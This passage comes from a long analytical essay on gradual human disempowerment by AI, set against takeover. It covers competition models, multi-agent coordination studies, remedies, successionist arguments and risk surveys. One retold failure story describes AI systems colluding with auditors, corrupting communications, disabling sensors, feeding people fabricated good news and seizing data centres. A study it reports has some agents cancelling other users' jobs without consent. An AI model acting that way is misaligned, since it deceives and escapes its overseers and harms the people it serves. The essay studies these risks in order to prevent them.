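A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* used a simple model to argue that competition is strong. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B asks for the same, on the condition that its people stay in charge. The more powerful group survives. The defender expected group A to win, but its people to lose control of the group.

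The sceptic asked why only one group could survive, and how much the condition would set a group back. If meeting it uses up a fifth of group B's resources once, group B will have four-fifths as much as its rival however long the two compete. If it keeps group B's annual growth 1 percentage point below its rival's, the ratio of group B's resources to its rival's will halve about every 69 years. The defender's conclusion requires a continuing loss. Requiring human approval of fast decisions might cause one, because people will not get any quicker. Building a system that reliably serves its owners might mostly cause a one-off loss, if later systems can reuse the method.

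Critch suggested how a country could lose even if its leaders wanted to preserve human values. A business culture that cares only about growth develops inside country A, too gradually to alarm anyone. It makes A richer, so country B tolerates a similar culture to keep up. The two business cultures have more in common with each other than with their countries, so they cooperate easily and eventually overwhelm both countries.

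Christiano did not see why companies in the two countries would cooperate. If American and Chinese companies both make widgets, an American company that shares its methods with a Chinese one loses business. Competition favours companies that charge for what they know. Critch answered that two companies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained by it, and the discussion ended soon after without agreement. Christiano's objection damages the claim that growth-minded companies would act as a bloc. It does not affect the rest of the story, since country B could relax its rules for fear of falling behind even if the companies never helped each other.

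### Failure with every report in order

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which people handle AI quite competently but still fail. AI runs factories, manages investments and designs drones. People can no longer judge its decisions, so they judge the results: the investor's balance goes up, customers like the products, and cities stay safe in war games.

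In one early mishap, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings that do not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city because they can corrupt the communications to make everything appear fine. Developers respond sensibly by penalising any result that later turns out to be false, adding cameras and satellites, and auditing the auditors. These measures work, and people become healthier, richer and better educated.

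By then machines are building the sensors and enforcing the treaties in ways nobody understands. People ask for watchdog systems to warn them, but a watchdog can always produce a frightening story, so people gradually stop reacting to the warnings. Eventually machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the incoming data with endless good news, which makes every measure of success look perfect. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

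Christiano's story ends in a takeover by many systems, although most of what leads up to it looks like displacement. Every machine was trying to make things look good to people afterwards, and none was trying to help them. Christiano stressed that the story was therefore not about helpful machines whose combined actions went wrong. For the story, he assumed that alignment was harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he actually expected.

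Competition matters too, because although people could still shut everything down for a while, the United States would become militarily irrelevant if it did so without China. Rohin Shah, who reviewed both this story and the Production Web, thought that each required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that largely fixing either one would make the story implausible. That gives people two ways to prevent such outcomes, and it explains why Critch and Christiano could read such similar stories and recommend different research.

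### Agents that each serve one user

Researchers have begun to test what happens when different people's AI agents share something scarce. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which every user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone, which they call a coordinator. They used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four users want 288 million tokens of AI output and have 100 million.
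- Four programmers each want a correction added to shared software before a deadline, but there is time to test only some of them.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find that patient another.
- Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a particular request, such as eating early because of medication.

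No agent had instructions to harm anyone, and the users' wishes left room for compromise. The table gives average results for two models when the agents could message each other.

| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** (value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Software deadline** (value of corrections added, as a share of the best possible) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
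| **Clinic** (urgent patient seen in time and the other patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. When teams sharing the computing budget could not message each other, they got only 7 per cent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, though, agents did as well or better without messages for four of the five models, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

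Much of the failure came from agents doing nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents were sometimes too forceful instead, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the shared orders, users' agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see the request only about half to two-thirds of the time when it went ahead with the order.

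Simple changes helped. Adding an agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value raised the scores of teams of four and eight above the coordinator's. Clearer instructions to the clinic's agents raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, also above the coordinator's. For shared orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed team attempts. Of Opus 5's failed attempts, 46 per cent succeeded when rerun unchanged, and 73 per cent succeeded when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

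These results support Critch's claim that serving each user faithfully does not automatically serve the group. They provide little evidence about whether aligned AI would let people be displaced. The tasks were short simulations, mostly written with the help of AI, and the coordinator had the advantage of seeing every request. An AI judge decided whether an agent had interfered without consent, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. Agents that served their users badly did not lose customers or go out of business. More capable models might also read messages that these agents did not. The harder problem is that the best remedies often required someone with authority over the whole group, such as a clinic manager who can write instructions, and the world economy has no equivalent.

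Similar agents can also fail by making the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads, and added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any single agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people took the less-crowded road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

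Small differences between AI agents' instructions can help a group complete more work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. With the model Sol, groups completed 6.0 jobs on average, 7.3 when each agent's instructions contained a different number, and 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same number. If most people relied on a few AI models for advice about displacement, advice that would help one person might do harm if everybody followed it at once.

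### Remedies for takeover and for displacement

| Remedy | Against a takeover | Against displacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Align or shut down particular systems** | Can remove the threat itself | Helps little if a competitor takes over the same business |
| **Ease competitive pressure** | Gives developers time to make systems safe | Makes it affordable to keep people involved |
| **Spread ownership** | Does little, since whoever seizes control can seize property | Gives people an income without wages |
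| **Keep people in decisions** | May expose a system's hidden aims | Works only if competitors do the same, or if the cost is small |
| **Measure human influence** | Can miss a system that hides its plans | Shows a slow decline while people can still respond |
| **Use AI to help rivals bargain** | Is dangerous if the AI systems collude | Could make agreements on limits easier to reach |

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* recommends that developers give AI systems strong preferences against displacing people, and that governments and companies reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. Critch admits that someone still has to work out what level is tolerable in each industry. One possible test is whether a tax or subsidy that voters would accept could cover what it costs an organisation to keep people in charge.

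Critch does not regard all competition as harmful. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed markets in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI, and Critch endorses this as a process that would protect people regardless of who took part. He also recommends learning from high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents because their routines catch mistakes no matter who makes them.

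Kulveit and co-authors group their proposals under four aims. They want researchers to measure how much influence people still have over the economy, politics and culture. They want to limit AI's influence, for instance by requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing the revenue they generate. They want to strengthen people's influence through faster, more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that speak for individual citizens. Finally, they call for research into how to keep a whole civilisation aligned with people, which they think nobody yet knows how to do.

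Measurement is the cheapest of these options and is particularly well suited to displacement. Statisticians could track people's share of income after tax, or how often officials reject an AI system's recommendations. Christiano's story illustrates the risk of relying on such figures. An official who rejected a tenth of recommendations at random, for instance, would score well for independence without having judged any of them.

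Keeping people involved in decisions is the most disputed remedy. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from AI that is more competent than people and well aligned with them, and compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that human involvement achieves little if powerful misaligned systems already run everything else. Human approval is most useful between these two cases, when nobody is sure how well aligned the systems are. Even then, people need a real option to refuse, which the officers in Critch's war story did not have.

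Researchers widely agree that better bargaining would help. Forethought's *Project Ideas* notes that failures to cooperate have wasted a great deal, and expects AI to change bargaining dramatically. Critch mentions smart contracts, programs that carry out a deal automatically, as a modest example of what technology can already do. He wants more researchers to study bargaining because companies will pay for alignment research anyway. Shulman thinks aligned AI could do much of the technical work later, and that the most important coordination problems will arise earlier, among the people developing AI. Christiano is also sceptical of much of the technical research Critch favours, and would rather improve how existing institutions cooperate.

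To prevent displacement, working on ownership and competitive pressure looks more promising than working on bargaining technology. People can survive a good deal of competition if they own enough land and capital, and they can survive some bad bargains if competition is mild enough. Alignment helps with both, because owners need AI systems that hand over the profits, and governments need systems that don't help companies evade the rules.

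### What would slowing down do?

On 30 November 2026, two leading developers made proposals for slowing AI down. One was Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

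OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The proposed measure is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

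Both sets of measures suit the takeover argument, in which the danger comes from systems much more capable than people. A few extra weeks of safety work at the right moment could matter, and enforced limits would matter much more. But a delay of weeks would hardly affect displacement, which takes decades. Anthropic's pause on releases affects displacement most directly, since businesses cannot replace staff with a model they cannot buy. However, the pause will end when the filters improve, and older models remain on sale.

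OpenAI's limits on superhuman ability would leave a larger gap, because a machine can take an accountant's job if it is cheaper and about as good. Developers could obey the limits fully while companies automated all the work that people do now. The limits could still help indirectly. To enforce them, rival companies would need ways to inspect one another's systems and punish cheating, and governments would need similar methods for a later agreement on how quickly to automate an economy.

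## Would peaceful displacement be a catastrophe?

Suppose every attempt to slow automation fails, and people lose their place in the economy without any AI system attacking them. Calling this an existential catastrophe still requires judging that the outcome is bad enough. Some people who accept the rest of the displacement argument think the outcome could be fine, and a few hope for it.

### Four outcomes

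Matthew Barnett, who thinks AI will probably push wages below subsistence within a century, complained in 2024 that writers use "disempowerment" for very different futures. Commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he said that its definition covered a world where people receive less than 1 per cent of all income but live very well, along with much worse ones. He considered the first world acceptable, and more or less what AI would bring by default. At least four outcomes need separate verdicts:

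1. People become poorer only relative to AI. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks while their own wealth grows, and they still run their own affairs.
2. People live comfortably but have no influence. AI systems provide for them and make every important decision.
3. The population shrinks. This could happen because people starve, but also without anyone dying early. If every couple had one child, 8 billion people would dwindle to about 8 million in ten generations.
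4. People die out.

Ord (2020) counts three kinds of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice*: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia "with little or no value". Peaceful displacement could lead to such a dystopia even if everyone in it were content. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopias (Pablo, 2023), Ord allows for "desired dystopias", which most or all of their inhabitants want. A classical utilitarian might count a world where everyone lives like today's most privileged citizens as a desired dystopia, because it would contain far less happiness than a world designed to maximise it.

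Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord's explanation that his term "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. Bostrom's definition already includes intelligent machines, but it also depends on whether their future is desirable. Assuming each outcome is permanent, the two definitions apply roughly as follows.

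| | Catastrophe on Bostrom's definition? | Catastrophe on Ord's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| **Poorer only relative to AI** | No, unless the machines waste their much larger share | No, unless people lose most of what they could have achieved |
| **Comfortable, without influence** | Only if the machines achieve little of value | Yes, unless the machines are moral agents |
| **Shrinking population** | Only if the machines achieve little of value | Yes, if the decline is drastic and the machines are not moral agents |
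| **Extinction** | Only if the machines achieve little of value | Yes, unless the machines are moral agents |

Even the first outcome could therefore be a catastrophe. If people kept 1 per cent of all resources for ever and machines did nothing worthwhile with the rest, most of the future's value would be lost, even if people felt rich.

Machines that enjoy their existence but cannot respond to moral argument might count as successors under Bostrom's definition but would not under Ord's. Greaves proposes a different test, under which replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI is both intelligent and sentient. She adds that even AI without feelings might pass if it created many other beings with good lives.

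### The case for sharing the future

When Kulveit posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on the EA Forum in January 2025, Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good. Economic growth has often reduced the relative power of some group. Aristocrats lost influence to industrialists, but they did not necessarily live worse. Some became industrialists themselves, and most other people ended up better off. Barnett argues that AI systems with their own goals could similarly trade with people to the benefit of both. He also thinks AI systems may matter morally, and compares them to children, who grow up to pursue their own aims.

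Ian Turner, another forum user, asked what people would have to sell if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people could live off their property, as pensioners do. He said the law would protect them, as it now protects each person from the rest of society, which could easily overpower any individual. Turner doubted that chimpanzees could have kept people out of their habitat by setting up a legal system. He also expected AI systems to invest better than people and eventually own all the capital.

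The comparison with the aristocracy supports the first outcome well. It is less reassuring about the other three, because a ruined aristocrat could still get a job. When someone asked Barnett about AI systems that lawfully buy up farmland until many people cannot provide for themselves, he said that mass destitution and death would be bad whether a human or an AI caused them. He does not expect this to happen in an economy that AI has made so rich.

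His moral argument does not depend on this forecast. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he predicts that unaligned AI systems will probably be conscious and share human moral concepts, and he considers it largely arbitrary to prefer human values to theirs. People already let children inherit the world without requiring them to share their parents' exact values.

Some digital minds might have even stronger claims than people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds much better than humans at turning resources into well-being, which *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* (Mathers and Arb, 2022) calls "super-beneficiaries". If only total well-being mattered, such minds should get everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives them 99.99 per cent of resources and people 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing,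 and people could still be very rich in a vastly larger economy. The compromise works better once the economy has spread into space, because on Earth alone people might need a tenth of the land just to feed themselves, as in the earlier example.

### Are AI systems our descendants?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that future AI systems are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape how that person and later generations behave. He says that for at least 10,000 years, most human genes in this sense have been culture rather than DNA. Developers are giving AI systems a taste for friendship, laughter and law, and those systems will tend to pass it on to the systems they build.

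Hanson compares fear of AI to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth because space is bigger and its inhabitants might one day dominate. Nobody lives in space yet, so people on Earth have no rivals there, and those who might one day go would be their descendants.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) dismisses Hanson's main passage as a basic failure to distinguish AIs from children. At the very least, a child inherits DNA and culture from its parents, while an AI inherits only culture, and parents may care about the difference. Hanson also writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation over later ones. One of his readers asked why that should influence anybody's decisions. The therapsids, distant ancestors of today's mammals, succeeded by the standard of natural selection, but they are all extinct and did not benefit from that success.

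In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson gives a further reason to welcome successors. He believes the dominant world culture is drifting into habits that cannot sustain it, because selection against them is too weak. He expects the world's population to start falling in a few decades, and small, fertile groups such as the Amish to overtake everyone else within a few centuries. Digital minds multiplying in a competitive economy would restore strong selection. Hanson writes that keeping them servile and tied to present human culture "looks a lot like slavery". But the Amish are human, so on his own account humanity would survive without digital minds. Under his remedy, machine cultures would dominate both these groups and the culture they would otherwise replace.

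He doesn't expect digital minds to exterminate people, and points out that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. A reader answered that foragers survived mainly in places that farmers could not easily reach or did not value. If people followed the same pattern, they would keep only the land that machines had no use for.

Others would accept extinction. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, people should let it. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AI systems had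 learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

### What existing people would lose

A small or vanishing population would not obviously be bad. Greaves explains that totalism, the view that the value of a world is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives, naturally implies that early extinction is bad. This is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. If every couple freely chose to have one child, it is hard to say who would be worse off. Totalists would count the missing lives as an enormous loss, unless machines with good lives took their place. Views that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness might not count the decline as bad at all.

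But if the population shrinks because people cannot afford food, the victims are existing people, and a person-affecting view clearly condemns this. Even a totalist who thinks the machines' happiness outweighs the deaths would have to explain why the machines could not have left some farmland for people.

Kulveit objects that humanity never agreed to be replaced. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about a succession are force and trickery. Displacement is a harder case for him because people agree to so many of the steps. For example, a landowner willingly sells a field to a data-centre company for a good price. But the tenant who farmed the field and the people who ate the crop had no say, and the landowner who agreed to one sale did not thereby agree to a world in which every field is sold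 to such companies.

Kulveit also stresses that replacing humanity could be irreversible. Nobody fully understands consciousness or what makes a life valuable, so people might destroy something important before they knew what it was. He would rather make humanity wiser before it decides whether to hand over to machines. This is a good argument for delay even if successors are a good idea in principle. Hanson could reply that, because culture is drifting, later generations might be in a worse position to decide.

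### Would anyone be there to benefit?

In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) warned that evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every form of being that people care about. In one scenario, an advanced society contains structures far more intricate than any that exist today, but nobody whose welfare matters. In *Superintelligence*, he called such a society "a Disneyland without children".

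Competition could eliminate conscious experience if it makes machines less efficient. Suppose two programs do a company's accounts equally well, but one feels nothing and uses slightly less electricity. Companies would gradually switch to the cheaper program without asking which one had feelings. But competition could not remove experience if it requires no extra resources, or if it comes with any sufficiently capable mind. Nobody has a test that would settle this, so Barnett's prediction that AI systems will be conscious is a guess, and much of his moral case depends on it.

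Conscious machines could still have terrible lives. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, competition favours nothing but intense, repetitive work. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, cautions against judging these workers' lives by how a present-day person would feel in their place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their loved ones again, but a company might copy only workers who enjoyed living that way.

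Happy workers might not be enough to make the future good either. One of Hanson's readers imagined showing the modern world to a Stone Age hunter-gatherer. The visitor would find most of it incomprehensible, but would recognise families, love and beauty, and so could care about such a future. A future of pristine, empty houses maintained by machines that wanted nothing else would mean nothing to the visitor. The reader argued that human descendants, however strange, would stay within the range of human minds and emotions, while machines might not. Hanson replied that the range of human minds was already terrifying enough.

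Bostrom argued in 2004 that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent these outcomes, by changing which traits help future minds succeed. Hanson wants competition to determine which traits succeed. Both think selection will shape future minds, but Hanson has much more trust than Bostrom in what it would favour.

### Why the idea of a successor spreads

Kulveit also tries to explain why people come to want AI to replace humanity. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, yet want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad about becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe, or want to be on the winning side. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir eases all of these feelings, because it lets the builders see themselves as heroes and see humanity's replacement as progress. The belief also draws on ideas people already respect, such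 as parenthood and the fight against prejudice.

AI systems may also spread the idea. Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can gain attention and resources from their users, although developers have commercial reasons to make their products seem harmless.

Kulveit expects these tensions to be strongest among people close to AI development. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, which is consistent with this, but the event was invitation-only and so is little evidence of how common the view is at those companies. His explanation has no bearing on whether the view is correct. He acknowledges setting that question aside, and lists his objections to the view separately. Opponents of a successor may have similar motives, since they can also see themselves as heroes and take comfort in believing that their own species is irreplaceable.

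### Facts and values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers, and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of 9,182 pairs. The guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from failures.

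Values and definitions mattered more when guests discussed AI's effect on human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion company Replika, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepted the measurements but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the benefit they were supposed to capture.

The debate about peaceful displacement includes disagreements about facts and about values. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says people would be unlikely to survive such a process for long, while Barnett expects them to live well. This is a factual dispute about land, property and law, and Barnett would call the outcome bad if he came to expect mass starvation. Whether machines will have experiences is also a question of fact, though nobody yet knows how to answer it.

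Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. If the machines were certain to be conscious and happy, and people would live in comfort until the last of them died of old age, Faggella could welcome this future, but Kulveit would still ask who had the right to choose it. Vox's reporter, Sigal Samuel, objects that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us", though Faggella could answer that a conscious machine is someone too.

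## How likely is each path, and what can be observed so far?

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely displacement is. Surveys of researchers usually cover AI catastrophe as a whole, and the few that break it down by how it would happen use different categories. Data on jobs, wages and electricity can already provide weak tests of some steps in the displacement argument.

### What researchers believe

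The survey that comes closest to separating takeover from displacement is old. In August 2020 its organisers wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in 2021, reports what they answered when told to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

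- A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Many systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking fail together, as in Christiano's "bang".
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure until people permanently lose some influence, as in Christiano's "whimper".
- AI makes a war between people worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.
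- Something else happens.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios, and 20 per cent for "something else". Individual researchers disagreed strongly about how likely each scenario was, despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, and 96 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, reporting a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6.

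The "whimper" is the closest of these to displacement, but it requires only the loss of "some influence", which is a weak criterion for a catastrophe. None of the named scenarios covers a world where aligned AI systems outcompete people, so anyone who feared that outcome had to choose "something else". Critch had not yet published the Production Web. One of the survey's organisers later acknowledged that the scenarios partly overlapped and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

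Takeover was still the most common risk scenario among the safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), though some worried more about inequality, failing institutions and gradual disempowerment.

Larger surveys tend to merge the two paths. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent when the audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question before it began. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, so a survey's result depends heavily on who takes part. Neither survey shows how much of the risk respondents attributed to a takeover.

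Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. If organisations carried on as usual, the experts saw a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030, and a 16.6 per cent chance from "competitive dynamics". The first category includes misuse and accidents. The second covers developers or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing one another, which could lead to a takeover as easily as to displacement. The two figures are therefore not estimates for takeover and displacement. Harm also counted as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output. The "inequality and unemployment" category is closer to the early stages of displacement, and the experts gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic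 harm even if people took practical precautions.

In March 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). This estimate does not cover outcomes in which people live on in comfort but without any influence.

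### Ten times less likely than what?

Few people have separately estimated the risk of displacement by aligned AI. Davidson, one of those who have, guesses that scenarios where everyone loses power even though alignment is solved are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe".

This comparison leaves out much of what others call displacement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats displacement by partly misaligned systems separately. If markets and culture push nearly everyone aside but a small elite stays in control, it classes the result as power concentration. Nobody in that world needs to have seized power, and most people would experience it as displacement.

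The guess is also a ratio with no baseline probability. If power concentration and misalignment each had a 10 per cent chance, displacement by aligned AI would have a 1 per cent chance, or about 2 per cent if Davidson meant a tenth of the two combined, which his wording allows. He spent only a couple of days on the notes.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and co-authors give no probability of their own but quote another researcher who sees a 40 per cent chance of a process between 2030 and 2040 that leads to human extinction in the 2040s. This researcher thinks the most likely cause is the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. The gap between this estimate and Davidson's is too large for different definitions alone to explain. Davidson expects a few dozen powerful people with honest AI advisers to stop the process before it reaches them.

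### Why the estimates are hard to compare

Official language does not separate the two paths either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "loss of control" both for people passively giving up control and for AI systems actively undermining it. It calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would have the same effect. Chin analyses sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. An estimate of "loss of control" could therefore refer to either path or to both.

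A gradual loss of human influence can make a later takeover easier, so the two paths would overlap even with better definitions. Once AI systems run the factories, the police and the tax office, fewer people can stop a system that tries to take control.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that people gradually lose most of their influence. If they do, the chance of a later takeover is 25 per cent, and if they don't, it is 5 per cent. The total chance of a takeover is then

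0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 9 per cent

In this example, the takeover follows a gradual loss of influence in 5 of those 9 percentage points. One researcher might count these cases as takeover because of how they end, and another as displacement because of how they began. The two would report very different numbers while agreeing about everything that could happen. Preventing the gradual loss would also cut the risk of takeover from 9 to 5 per cent.

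### Catastrophe, recovery and permanence

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, suggest dividing the risk according to whether a disaster happens on the way. Let p be the probability that AI contributes to a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation. Let Q be the chance that, if this happens, humanity still avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. Then

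existential risk from catastrophes = p × (1 − Q)

total existential risk = p × (1 − Q) + probability of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe

A takeover using biological weapons belongs in the first term. Displacement belongs mostly in the second, because people could permanently lose their influence during decades of prosperity. If p is 10 per cent, Q is 90 per cent and the second term is 2 per cent, the total is 3 per cent. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would lower the total only to 2.5 per cent, and better plans for rebuilding after a disaster would not affect the second term.

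The formula organises the quantities but does not estimate them, and Sienicki and Sienicki supply no numbers for it. Q can also be a misleading measure of progress. If new safeguards prevented most of the recoverable catastrophes and half of the unrecoverable ones, p in the example might fall from 10 to 1.5 per cent and the unrecoverable part from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe would have halved, but Q would have fallen from 90 to 67 per cent.

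Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that irreversibility must be argued for separately. A society that has not recovered after fifty years might still recover later. The argument is easy to make for a takeover, because whoever holds power can block every attempt to take it back. Extinction is permanent by nature. If people survive displacement, the most plausible reason it would be permanent is that they have come to depend on AI. A government might keep the legal right to switch off its AI systems but be unable to, because nobody remembers how to run the hospitals without them. It could prepare for this by maintaining separate backup systems, keeping some staff trained and rehearsing the switch to working without AI. Such displacement is permanent only if people neglect these preparations or competition makes them too expensive.

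### What the displacement argument predicts

The first five claims in the displacement argument are predictions, while the sixth, that the outcome would be a catastrophe, is partly a judgement about values.

| Claim | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does nearly all valuable work** | People have to steer less and less of what AI does | The need for people levels off while models keep improving |
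| **Organisations without people win** | Firms with the fewest human decisions gain customers | Firms that keep people involved do just as well |
| **People lose bargaining power** | Wages fall behind output for decades | Wages keep up with output |
| **Resources go to other uses** | Food, housing and power take a growing share of ordinary incomes | Supply grows as fast as machines' demand |
| **Nobody reverses the process** | Countries drop their limits on automation to stay competitive | Countries keep their limits and stay prosperous |

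### How much work still needs people?

AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October 2026, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This counts against the idea that AI has already made programmers unnecessary at a leading developer, but it doesn't show how much work people did. A change counts the same whether a programmer typed one sentence of guidance or wrote half of the code. The figure could stay at 88 per cent even if the time people spent on each change fell by nine-tenths and the company needed far fewer programmers for the same number of changes.

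Other forecasts point to rapid improvement. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) quotes research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) forecasting that by 2029 AI could succeed at most of the tasks studied 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Success here means "minimally sufficient" quality, which may not be enough for work where one failure in ten causes serious losses.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance, property and manufacturing. Where these companies used generative AI, employees moved from doing tasks to supervising them. Lawyers reviewed clauses the software had found, and some customer-service staff monitored a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves. This is the reverse of version 1a of the Production Web, in which software takes over management first and leaves people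 to carry out its instructions.

The companies also adopted AI less automatically than the second claim suggests. After about a year of free experiments, finance departments began to ask what the tools were worth, and managers differed widely in how they used them. Some software engineers reported doing a week's work in a fraction of the time, which might mean companies will need fewer engineers, but other organisations expected to use the time saved to work through a backlog of projects. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills jobs required.

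The study relied on interviews, mostly with large employers at an early stage, so it cannot show whether supervision will last. Airline pilots have supervised autopilots since the 1950s and are still well paid. But supervision can become a formality. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people who must constantly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention and may lose the skills needed to judge those actions. Counting supervisors would not detect either problem.

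### Jobs and income

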